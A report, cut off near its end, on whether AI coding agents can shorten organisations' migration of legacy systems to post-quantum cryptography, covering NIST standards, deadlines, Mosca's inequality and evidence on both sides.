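# Using AI coding agents to speed up post-quantum cryptography migration of legacy systems

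## The new standards, the deadlines and what a migration involves

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a group of algorithms designed to run on ordinary computers and resist attacks by quantum computers. Governments want it to replace the public-key cryptography in almost every computer system, from websites and payment cards to satellites. A migration is the process of replacing the old algorithms in a system, from finding them to switching them off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards much of the world's industry follows, estimates that moving all deployed technology to the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

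Much of the migration time will go on legacy systems, which are older systems still in use that are expensive or risky to change. Coding agents may shorten this work. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until it stops or runs out of budget. Some people expect agents to cut the whole migration to a few years. Others think writing code was never what made migration slow, and some do not want agents to write cryptographic code at all.

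### What the old algorithms do

Most encrypted traffic uses a symmetric cipher such as AES, which scrambles and unscrambles data with the same secret key. A browser and a bank's server that have never met must first agree on that key over a line on which anyone may be listening. This step is called key establishment. In the elliptic-curve version, both sides start from the same public point on a curve. Each picks a secret number, multiplies the point by it and sends the other the result. Each then multiplies the result it received by its own secret number, which gives both sides the same point, and they derive the key from it. An eavesdropper sees both results but would have to work back from one of them to a secret number, and for the usual curves nobody has published a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

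A digital signature instead shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A phone checks a signature before it installs an update, and a browser checks the signature on a website's certificate, the file that ties the site's name to its public key. RSA, the other widely used system, can do both jobs. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovered the primes could compute the private key.

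### Why a quantum computer would break them

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do both of these backward calculations quickly. For RSA, his method turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. Take the number 15, and multiply 7 by itself again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start over, so the pattern has length 4. Go to the halfway point of the pattern, where the remainder is 4. One less than 4 is 3, one more is 5, and these are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another.)

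An ordinary computer cannot find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time when the number is hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer could hold many powers in one combined state and use interference to make the length appear when it measures the result. Elliptic curves contain a similar pattern, so the same machine would break them too. Symmetric ciphers have no known pattern of this kind, so AES with 256-bit keys stays on the list of approved algorithms for US national security systems that Stern (2026) presented for the National Security Agency (NSA).

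Nobody has built such a machine, and forecasts differ widely. NIST notes that some people think one could be built in less than ten years, and Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports warnings from Microsoft and others that one could come within five.

Some of the danger exists already, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. This attack, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", works because the recording includes the messages that established the key. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University interviewed in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called it a real issue for information that has to stay confidential for a long time, such as medical histories, and less of one for brief events such as logging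 in to a website. Official plans generally put key establishment first because forging a signature later cannot compromise a session that has already ended. Signatures still pose a long-term risk, though, because a car or satellite that leaves the factory with a fixed key for checking updates will trust that key for as long as it runs.

### The three standards and their sizes

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM (FIPS 203) establishes keys, and ML-DSA (FIPS 204) and SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) make digital signatures. NIST is still evaluating more signature schemes, including HAWK. In July 2026, an Anthropic model recovered working HAWK keys at a small challenge size, but no deployed system uses HAWK, as *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains.

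With ML-KEM, one computer generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to another computer. The second computer uses that key to produce a new secret and a ciphertext that hides it, then sends back the ciphertext. The first computer recovers the secret with its private key. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA rests on lattice problems. Roughly, the public key is a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors, and the private key is the solution. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with the errors on any kind of computer. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for longer than lattice problems, so SLH-DSA serves as a fallback in case lattice problems prove easier to solve than expected,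 though its signatures are very long.

The table gives sizes for common versions of each algorithm. The third column gives the size of the second party's reply (for key establishment) or of one signature.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve key establishment, P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| Elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA), P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-3072, either job | 384 | 384 |
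| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (small signatures) | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f (fast signing) | 32 | 17,088 |

Regenscheid (2026) of NIST told a conference in March that the new algorithms run about as fast as the old ones, but that he expected their sizes to cause trouble where bandwidth is scarce, for example in GPS signals and messages between vehicles. The NSA asks for the larger versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, in national security systems. A legacy system may use one RSA key both to receive secrets and to sign documents. The new standards split these jobs, so that key needs two different replacements.

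Many organisations will first use hybrids, which combine a classical and a post-quantum algorithm so that security holds if either one does. The common version on the web runs X25519, an elliptic-curve method, beside ML-KEM-768 and mixes the two secrets into one key, which an attacker can get only by breaking both. The key material in the browser's opening message grows from 32 bytes to 1,216. Signatures are harder to combine because the party checking them has to insist on both. If it accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that NIST's final transition plan confirms a path for hybrid key exchange through FIPS 140, the validation scheme for cryptographic products sold to US agencies. NIST also warns that hybrids add complexity, cost and security risks. They also leave a second, smaller migration for later, when the organisation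 drops the classical half.

### The stages of a migration

NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* divides migration into preparation, inventory, risk assessment and planning, and execution. To illustrate these stages, suppose an insurer runs a twenty-year-old claims system. The system receives medical claims from hospitals over encrypted connections, signs each payment instruction it sends to a bank, and keeps the signatures in a database as evidence.

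The insurer starts with a cryptographic inventory, a record of where it uses cryptography and with which algorithms, keys and data. The search has to extend beyond its own code. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST's transition plan (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), covers network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, the infrastructure that issues certificates, and applications. The web server may encrypt the hospital connections, while the signing key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and never releases the key. The program that calls the device may be in a language that few of the staff still read. Specialised tools can do some of the searching. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) is an inventory in a standard machine-readable format. A US executive order of June 2026 requires public guidance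 on its minimum contents within 270 days, or by about March 2027.

Many organisations have not got this far. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and NIST had urged them to draw up roadmaps, take inventories, assess risks and talk to their vendors. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it reviewed. It cited gaps in expertise, inventories, funding processes and testing plans.

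The insurer then ranks its systems by risk, based on how long each kind of data must stay secret, how exposed the connection is and how hard the system will be to change. The hospital connections go first, since an attacker could be recording medical claims now to decrypt later. The payment signatures can wait a little, unless the device holding the key takes years to replace.

In the design stage, the insurer picks algorithms, decides whether to use hybrids, and agrees with the hospitals and the bank on how their systems will choose between the old and new algorithms. The bank has to be able to check an ML-DSA signature before the insurer sends the first one, so for some time both systems must handle old and new signatures. Programmers or coding agents change the code only after this stage.

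Testing has to go beyond whether the program runs. A known-answer test compares the program's output with published correct outputs for fixed inputs. An interoperability test checks that the program and an independent implementation accept each other's keys, signatures or messages. Vendors test their implementations against each other in this way in NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* project.

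The insurer then deploys the changes one system at a time, with a way to roll back if something fails. It needs new certificates, and new firmware or a new device to hold the signing key. Its archived signatures may have to stand up in court, so it must also re-sign or timestamp those records with a post-quantum algorithm while the old algorithm is still trustworthy.

Last, the insurer switches the old algorithm off. This step is easy to put off, but much of the benefit depends on it. While a server still accepts the old key exchange, an attacker who can interfere with the connection may be able to force it to use that weaker option. Someone who can forge ECDSA signatures can still order payments as long as the bank accepts them.

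### Why one library call is not enough

In the insurer's code, signing may be a single line that calls a cryptographic library, and a programmer can change that line in minutes. But the rest of the system may not have room for the new signature. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, while an ECDSA signature on the P-256 curve takes up to 72 in the format that most libraries use. The original programmer may therefore have set aside a fixed-size buffer of 72 bytes in memory and made the database column 72 bytes wide.

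If the program copies the new signature into the old buffer without checking its length, it overwrites adjacent memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker break in. The database may reject the row. Under some settings it will instead cut the value to 72 bytes and store it, which is worse, because the payment goes out and nobody notices until an auditor tries to check the signature months later.

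Other parts of the system depend on the same assumption. A message format that stores a signature's length in one byte cannot record a length above 255. The nightly file for the bank may have fixed-width columns. Microsoft's SQL Server limits the key of a clustered index, which sets the order of a table's rows, to 900 bytes, so a table ordered by public key cannot take a 1,312-byte one. Signatures for 100 million payments grow from about 6 gigabytes to 242. A search for cryptographic calls would miss all of these places because none of them contains a cryptographic function.

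Some changes are much easier, such as upgrading an ordinary web connection, where current libraries handle the new key exchange and updating them may be most of the work. Old systems that built their own protocols can be harder to migrate. With elliptic curves, two parties who already hold each other's public keys can compute a shared secret without exchanging any message, but ML-KEM always requires one party to send the other a ciphertext. A protocol that depends on the older property needs a redesign. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes replacing algorithms in protocols, applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructures while keeping operations going.

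### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca, of the University of Waterloo, gave the standard way to judge whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose the insurer must keep medical claims secret for 10 years, its migration takes 10 years, and the cryptography is broken in 15. Then x + y is 20, which is 5 more than z. A claim sent at the end of the migration, in year 10, must stay secret until year 20, but an attacker who recorded it can read it in year 15. Every claim sent between year 5 and year 10 could be read too early, by up to five years. If the migration took 7 years, only two years of claims would be exposed this way, and if it took 5, none would be.

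Now suppose the cryptography is broken in 8 years. Claims must stay secret for 10 years, so no migration is fast enough to protect them all. Any that an attacker recorded during the past two years will be readable before their 10 years are up. A faster migration still helps, because each year of delay exposes another year of claims.

Coding agents can shorten y, the migration time, but not the time a medical record stays sensitive. The relevant y is the time it takes to protect the particular data at risk. If an insurer migrates its hospital connections in the second year, y is 2 for the claims, even if the rest of its systems take ten years. Migrating the riskiest data first can therefore provide some of the benefit of faster coding. Combining the two approaches helps most where the riskiest data sits in the oldest code.

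### The deadlines

Official timetables set a limit on y from outside. The main ones, as they stood at the start of December 2026, are these.

| Date | Set by | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems must support the NSA's post-quantum suite, CNSA 2.0 |
| 2028 | UK | Organisations finish finding their cryptography and have an initial plan |
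| End of 2030 | US executive order | High-value assets and high-impact federal systems use PQC for key establishment |
| After 2030 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves are deprecated |
| 2031 | UK | Organisations complete their highest-priority migrations |
| End of 2031 | US executive order | The same federal systems use PQC for digital signatures |
| 2035 | US and UK | Federal agencies finish, and UK organisations complete migration of all systems |
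| After 2035 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves are disallowed |

NIST's dates come from its final transition plan of 27 October 2026. Roughly, "deprecated" means an organisation may still use an algorithm at its own risk, and "disallowed" means it may not use the algorithm at all under NIST's standards. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so an agency cannot get a later deadline by using longer RSA keys. NIST left five years between the two steps to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time.

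Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set the federal dates of 2030 and 2031. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises the reasons for the order, including the worry that foreign actors are already collecting encrypted data. The order puts the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Cyber Director in charge of the transition. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs each agency to rank its critical systems and write a plan, but excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) attributes the 2035 date for everything else to the order, while EconoTimes traces it to an earlier directive, National Security Memorandum 10.

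The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its three dates as guidance in March 2025. Canada, Australia and Japan have milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and 2030, according to Coker. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare set 2029 as their target for full migration.

NIST's own estimate for the migration is 10 to 20 years. Counted from the publication of the standards in August 2024, that ends between 2034 and 2044, so only the low end of the range meets the 2035 deadline. The systems that come first have about four years left. NIST wrote that the executive order's deadlines "leave little margin".

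### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but they still called on industry to upgrade quickly. On the same day the NSA told owners and vendors of national security systems to speed up their migrations immediately, and advised them to list their vulnerable algorithms and make future replacements easier. It also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that are not on the government's approved list for such systems, though it did not describe those methods as broken. Where an upgrade is not yet possible, the NSA said,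 larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) urges organisations to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed it.

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA had not identified the companies either. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this seemed to refer to lattice papers Anthropic had published on 30 November, and not to the private findings. He also reported that NIST had promised a more aggressive deprecation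 timeline soon. NIST may therefore bring forward its 2030 and 2035 dates.

Experts whom Geller (2026) consulted on 3 December for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI partly confirmed people's fears, saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, and must rely on the same few organisations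 for both the reassurance and the case for urgency.

The news means that z in Mosca's inequality, the time until the old algorithms can be broken, no longer depends on quantum hardware alone. A better attack on an ordinary computer would also break them, and nobody could predict it by tracking the progress of quantum machines. That strengthens the case for migrating quickly, but Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one and to take down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the warnings as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

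Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They did not say whether coding agents are doing the work. Both are young companies with mostly recent software, so an insurer with twenty-year-old programs could not count on the same pace, even if both companies finish on time.

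## The case that agents can cut the migration to a few years

People who expect agents to cut the migration to a few years argue that most of the cost comes from finding and changing code in a very large number of places. They say the changes are repetitive and resemble work that agents already do at scale, such as patching security flaws and modernising old applications. Once agents take over most of the labour, they argue, a migration that would have taken a decade or more should take a few years.

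Jeff Wang, an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in December 2026 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business AWS, that companies must change the encryption in "tons and tons of systems", and that this is "not that much different than patching a lot of systems for vulnerabilities" (Anthony, 2026, *Post-quantum encryption upgrades could fall to cloud AI agents*). In June, Chugani (2026) called AI the "only realistic way" to finish so large a job before the deadlines in *AI-Accelerated Quantum Cryptography*, an article for the IEEE Computer Society. Campbell (2026) makes the most detailed case in *Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration*, a preprint from May that projects two to four years for the systems most exposed to attack.

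Wang has the clearest commercial interest, since his company, Cognition, sells agents for this kind of work. In the week he spoke, Cognition raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion and connected Devin to AWS Transform, Amazon's service for modernising old applications. Chugani works on security at Oracle's cloud business, though he wrote in his own name. Campbell is an independent researcher who declares no outside funding and no conflict of interest.

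### Why the work looks suited to agents

The insurer's claims system gives the argument some support. Replacing the signing call takes minutes, and the other edits are small. The slow part is finding every buffer, column and file format that assumes a short signature, which means reading a great deal of old code that few of the insurer's staff can read.

Campbell blames this shortage of attention for much of the delay. A few specialists can study only so much code at once, so one team finds the cryptography, another then plans the changes, and programmers then make them. Agents can read many programs at the same time. He expects them to help most with mechanical edits such as swapping a library, changing a length field or enlarging a buffer, and least where someone must judge whether a partner's systems are ready or how much risk to accept.

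*Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change* (Kerner, 2026) also treats finding vulnerable cryptography as a central difficulty, but includes systems that vendors control. If the insurer rents its payment software and cannot see the source, its agents cannot edit the code. The vendor's agents might, if the vendor chooses to do the work.

It is less clear that finding and changing code makes up most of the cost. Chugani gives no breakdown. Campbell names three main costs of a fast migration, none of which cheaper code would remove: updating firmware and chips, running many projects at once, and checking every change across certificate systems and the gateways between secure networks. He ranks the checking highest.

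Some organisations have also protected their connections with almost no new code. *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes* (Martin, 2026) describes how the password manager 1Password upgraded its use of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The company first changed one policy setting on its servers, which let compatible browsers use the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768. By September 2026 it had changed one software dependency in its own apps, which covered the remaining connections. Martin credits crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the systems that use them.

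Replit hosts the apps that customers build with its coding agent. It switched all their published apps to hybrid key exchange over the weekend before the NSA's December warning. In *Encryption just had its Y2K moment. And Replit is*, its technology chief, Chávez (2026), attributes this to central hosting, which let the company make the change once for everyone, and does not credit agents.

Neither company had to search through twenty-year-old programs, and both changes concern key exchange, so signatures still have to be migrated. A supporter of agents can accept both cases and reply that agents would matter in the remaining work, on systems whose cryptography sits in hundreds of places. That is a narrower claim, because the easy connections never needed ten years and agents can save time only on the rest.

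### What agents have done on similar work

Devin illustrates how such an agent would work on the insurer's system. It runs on its own virtual machine, where it can build and test a program without using anyone's laptop. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin splits a large task among parallel agents in the cloud, manages them and reports back. It produces pull requests, which are proposed code changes for a person to review. Through AWS Transform, a customer can keep the part of Devin that coordinates the work inside its own AWS account, which may reassure a bank or insurer worried about its code leaving the company.

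In announcing its partnership with AWS, Cognition (2026) says its agent Devin modernises old applications by analysing the existing system, recreating its behaviour, writing replacement code and testing the new system against known outputs. The company expects this to shorten modernisation "from years to months".

The figure closest to a legacy migration comes from one project in COBOL, a language from 1959 that still runs many bank and insurance systems. EconoTimes' *Cognition Integrates Devin With AWS Transform as NSA Urges Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that, by Cognition's account, the work took eight days with Devin against about eight months under typical conditions, which is about 30 times faster. EconoTimes adds that a single project does not show how fast other codebases would move, and the eight months is an estimate. Wang also told his interviewers that merged code changes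 inside Cognition had risen 40-fold over the past year, and by another 50% in the two months since the company introduced persistent agents with standing roles. A young software company that builds agents is an unusually favourable setting, and more merged changes may not mean that projects finish sooner.

*Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google*, a 2025 paper by Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, gives a fuller account of a migration with language models. Google needed to move identification numbers from 32 bits to 64 because a signed 32-bit number cannot go above about 2.1 billion, and the company was approaching that limit. The numbers passed through a great many files, whose code often treated them as ordinary integers. Software located the places that might need a change, a language model wrote most of the edits, and developers reviewed them.

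Over twelve months, three developers carried out 39 such migrations. They submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand. There was no control group, so this estimate depends on their memory of the older projects. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, which suggests that agents could save more time today.

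Of the published cases, Google's looks most like the insurer's problem. In both, a value becomes too big for the space reserved for it, and someone must trace it through variables, messages and databases to make room. But Google owned all the code, kept it in one searchable place and had tests for much of it. Google could also widen a number without changing its meaning, whereas the insurer's bank must start checking a different kind of signature.

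Amazon reported a larger saving. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's AI tool had cut the average time to upgrade an application to Java 17 from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. He wrote that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that developers had accepted 79% of the generated changes without further edits. He estimated the saving at 4,500 developer-years. Amazon sells the tool, and Jassy did not publish how the company had calculated the saving.

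A Java upgrade suits an agent because the program should behave the same afterwards, so if the old tests still pass, the upgrade has probably worked. Each team can also upgrade its application without waiting for anyone outside the company. Cognition's method relies on the same continuity, since it checks a new system against the old one's outputs. A cryptographic migration has to change the signature, so the old output cannot be used to check the new one. The insurer can use NIST's known answers to check that a library computes ML-DSA correctly, but it still has to find out whether the bank accepts its payments.

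Spotify's engineers use a background agent called Honk for migrations across thousands of code repositories. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes running the checks on each change separately from the agent, pushing teams towards standard ways of building software, and dealing with the bottlenecks that automated pull requests created. The standardisation matters because an agent that has learned to change one service can repeat the change across a thousand similar ones, whereas an insurer's legacy programs from different decades may each need their own solution.

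The comparison with patching therefore holds best for the code edits. Agents can probably enlarge the buffers as quickly as they upgrade Java, but old protocols that ML-KEM does not fit need a new design. Wang described the move to post-quantum algorithms as putting "more encryption up front", which makes it sound as if the existing design only needs strengthening.

### The projection of two to four years

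Campbell's baseline for a full migration without AI is 5 to 10 years for a small organisation and 12 to 15 or more for a large enterprise, which has more systems, more connections between them and deeper certificate hierarchies. Both figures come from two of his earlier papers and are broadly in line with NIST's estimate of 10 to 20 years for all deployed technology. A large enterprise that started in 2026 without AI would finish between 2038 and 2041 or later, well after the 2035 deadlines.

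He projects that organisations using AI could move their most exposed systems in two to four years, with about three as his central figure. A small civilian agency that mostly uses cloud services might manage it in two. A defence organisation with radios, satellites and separately certified hardware could do it in about four, but only if it reorganised how it approves and supervises the work. Organisations starting in May 2026 would therefore finish between 2028 and 2030, in time for the US executive order's first deadline.

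Campbell assumes teams of people working with AI, and expects the saving to differ by phase:

| Phase | What AI would change | Campbell's rating of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Cuts 6 to 18 months at a large enterprise to days | Strongest evidence |
| Planning | Maps dependencies and tries out message sizes before anyone writes code | Moderate evidence |
| Execution | Drafts changes to many systems at once | Weakest evidence, strongest theory |
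| Validation | Writes tests and analyses failures, but leaves specialist cryptographic checks to people | Moderate evidence |
| Assurance (monitoring afterwards) | No shortening | Does not apply |

The evidence behind these ratings comes mostly from security research. Campbell relies on Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026 and restricted to selected partners. The model produced 181 working exploits for a version of the Firefox browser, compared with two from the earlier Opus 4.6. He also cites the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%. He reasons that a model that can find and exploit flaws must also be able to read large codebases and identify the cryptography in them. That is plausible for source code, but it does not cover keys in hardware devices or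 programs whose source code the insurer has lost.

Campbell's figures of two and four years do not come from measured speeds. He bases the lower end on what Anthropic had shown Mythos could do and the middle on the pace of migration in his own earlier papers. For the upper end, he asks how long defenders will have such models to themselves. He cites an analysis from the Alan Turing Institute in London that puts the average gap between the leading closed models and models that anyone can download at three months, with gaps of 5 to 22 months on some benchmarks.

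So the window is partly an estimate of how fast organisations need to move before attackers have similar tools. By that standard it looks too long, because even a 22-month gap is shorter than two years. Campbell calls the four-year end generous, rates the uncertainty as high, and says the exact figures are a modelling choice that the evidence about AI capabilities does not settle. The projection is a model of what could happen, and he wrote that nobody had yet completed a post-quantum migration at enterprise scale with help from a frontier model.

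The headline comparison also sets baselines of 5 to 15 years for a full migration against two to four years for only the most exposed systems. Campbell says he does not expect a full migration within four years. An organisation that migrated its riskiest systems first would protect them well before the end of a 13-year programme even without AI, so the gap between 13 years and three overstates what agents contribute.

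By his own figures, a 13-year migration would still take about 11.5 years if agents cut discovery from 18 months to almost nothing. Most of the saving therefore has to come from execution, where he has the least evidence.

A short calculation shows how much the calendar could shrink. Suppose a migration takes T years, a share p of that time goes on work that agents can do, and they do it s times faster. If everything else stays the same and the steps still follow one another, the new time is

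T × (1 − p + p/s)

If agents work ten times faster and can do the work that takes up half of a 13-year migration, the migration would take about 7 years. If that work takes up 80% of the time, the migration would take about 3.6 years. The share has to be at least 77% to get below four years. When it is one half, even faster agents would hardly help, because the other half alone takes six and a half years.

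Campbell proposes getting around this limit by overlapping the phases. Programmers can start changing the first systems while others are still searching, and the insurer can order a new signing device while agents edit the software that will use it. Organisations could do this without AI, but they would need far more specialists at the same time, and agents would supply much of that labour. Campbell does not expect this to be cheaper overall, because the organisation needs more people and test equipment at the peak. He also warns that adding AI to an unchanged plan would bring only a fraction of the time saving.

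He assumes that three kinds of delay will not get shorter. Organisations have fixed cycles for approving changes to live systems. Regulators and auditors work to their own schedules, including for FIPS 140-3 validation and security authorisations for government systems. Organisations replace hardware such as security modules, military radios and embedded devices when budgets and product lifetimes allow. In his model these delays overlap with one another and with the software work, and organisations with more of them take closer to four years.

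Chugani reaches a similar conclusion despite his stronger language. In his timetable, a medium or large company starts with an inventory in 2026, tests hybrid key exchange in 2027 and extends it to customer-facing systems in 2028. By 2030 it uses the old algorithms only in documented exceptions. Embedded devices, industrial control systems and some hardware security modules take until 2033 to 2035. So although he thinks AI is indispensable, his timetable for the whole job is seven to nine years, and the "few years" apply to the software that a company controls.

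### Organisations using AI on their own migrations

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many of the world's websites, has said the most about using AI for its own migration. Its *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal tool it is building to find cryptography across its code and show what depends on it. Campbell thinks the evidence is strongest for this discovery phase. Cloudflare aims to finish in 2029. Ferreira's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* (2026) reports that the company will start using quantum-safe website certificates in 2027.

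Three years from 2026 would fall inside Campbell's window, but Cloudflare had already done much of its migration, since it was using post-quantum encryption wherever the other side supported it. Its remaining work is largely on signatures. ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026) reports that Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare expected this work to take "years, not months", because software depends on long chains of other software and everyone relies on outside vendors. Cognition promises to turn years into months for modernising applications. Both claims could be right, since a company can modernise its own application without waiting for its vendors.

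Cognition is moving its own systems to hybrid key exchange, and Anthony says the company is using Devin to do its post-quantum work. Neither he nor EconoTimes reports how many systems Devin has changed or how long it took. Replit plans to have its security scanner find weak encryption in customers' apps and fix it automatically within weeks, which would be a more direct test of agents than Replit's central switch.

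No organisation appears to have published a comparison of how long a post-quantum migration took with agents and how long similar work took without them. Campbell suggests measuring how long discovery takes compared with the old 6 to 18 months, how many code changes a team completes, and how often it has to redo them. He also predicts that approval and certification times will stay roughly constant. If they fell, his projection would be too cautious. He would count the projection as wrong if organisations used AI fully, reorganised around it and still needed five years or more for their most important systems.

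## The case that code is not what makes migration slow

Those who doubt that agents will save many years accept that agents write code quickly, but argue that an organisation spends much of a migration waiting, perhaps for a chip that supports the new algorithms, a supplier's next release, a standards committee or the bank at the other end of the connection. Even if an agent finished the insurer's code by next week, the old signatures could still be in use years later.

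Most of the evidence comes from large companies that started migrating before coding agents were much use. Their engineers wrote to help other organisations plan, not to judge what agents can do. Meta (2026) divides its most urgent applications into those it can migrate right away and those that may have to wait for somebody outside the company. It says it depends on standards bodies, hardware makers, and the engineers who write production-quality cryptographic libraries. Agents could speed up the library engineers' work, but have much less influence over standards bodies and hardware makers.

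### Keys fixed in hardware

Many devices check their own firmware when they start. A small program in permanent memory checks the firmware's signature against a public key that the factory fixed in the chip. Engineers call this the hardware root of trust, because every later check relies on it. The design is secure because nobody can change the program or the key, but for the same reason nobody can replace an RSA key with an ML-DSA one. The manufacturer can send out new firmware that uses ML-DSA for everything else, but the device will still accept any firmware signed with the old key until its chip is replaced.

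Meta treats applications with keys built into hardware as more urgent than those it can patch with a software update, although both are at risk only once somebody can forge signatures.

Devices that can take updates often go without them. Forescout, a security company that tracks the devices on its customers' networks, checked which ones run a version of the remote-login program OpenSSH that supports PQC. In its 2026 data, 50% of ordinary IT devices did, compared with 28% of internet-connected gadgets, 16% of industrial control equipment and 6% of medical devices. All four figures had grown since August 2025, with medical devices growing fastest, but Forescout thinks the specialised devices are unlikely to finish migrating this decade at the current pace. The OpenSSH code already exists, so hospitals and factories with older versions are waiting for a manufacturer to ship it or for someone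 to install it.

### Suppliers and unfinished standards

The insurer buys most of its cryptography inside other products, so its timetable depends on when their makers release new versions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has sorted product categories by how far along they are in adopting post-quantum cryptography (PQC). According to *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC*, a summary by PQShield, which sells post-quantum products, PQC is widely available in browsers, web servers, cloud platforms, chat software and disk encryption. CISA adds that even these products often use post-quantum algorithms to protect data but not yet for every signature. Other categories are still in transition.

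Links between offices have been slower to get post-quantum encryption than web traffic. Many companies join their sites with IPsec, a protocol that encrypts all traffic between two networks and often runs on specialised boxes from different makers. Cloudflare released post-quantum encryption for its IPsec service in April 2026, after confirming that it worked with Cisco and Fortinet equipment. By then, the same kind of protection already covered more than two-thirds of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare. The company blamed the delay on the difficulty of making products work together at internet scale while also meeting the needs of specialised hardware.

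Suppliers in turn wait for standards. After NIST publishes an algorithm, someone still has to decide how each protocol will carry it, usually the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for internet protocols. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that the company's engineers had expected many of these decisions by the end of 2024, but many were still open in October 2025.

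Settling two questions about ML-DSA certificates took almost a year. One was whether the signing device should receive the whole message or only a hash of it. The other was how to store a private key. Nearly everyone agreed that the best format was a 32-byte seed from which a computer can regenerate the full key. But some vendors had already created keys and thrown away the seeds, so the IETF allowed three formats. Hybrid signatures involved still more choices, and their draft standard contained 18 variants, down from 26 a year earlier.

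An agent could write code for all three key formats in minutes. People with different products and customers took a year to agree, and their compromise gave everyone else more variants to support and test.

### Both ends have to change

Web connections are easier to migrate because a browser and a server can each add post-quantum key exchange independently. They use it once both support it and fall back to the old method until then. Even so, adoption varies widely.

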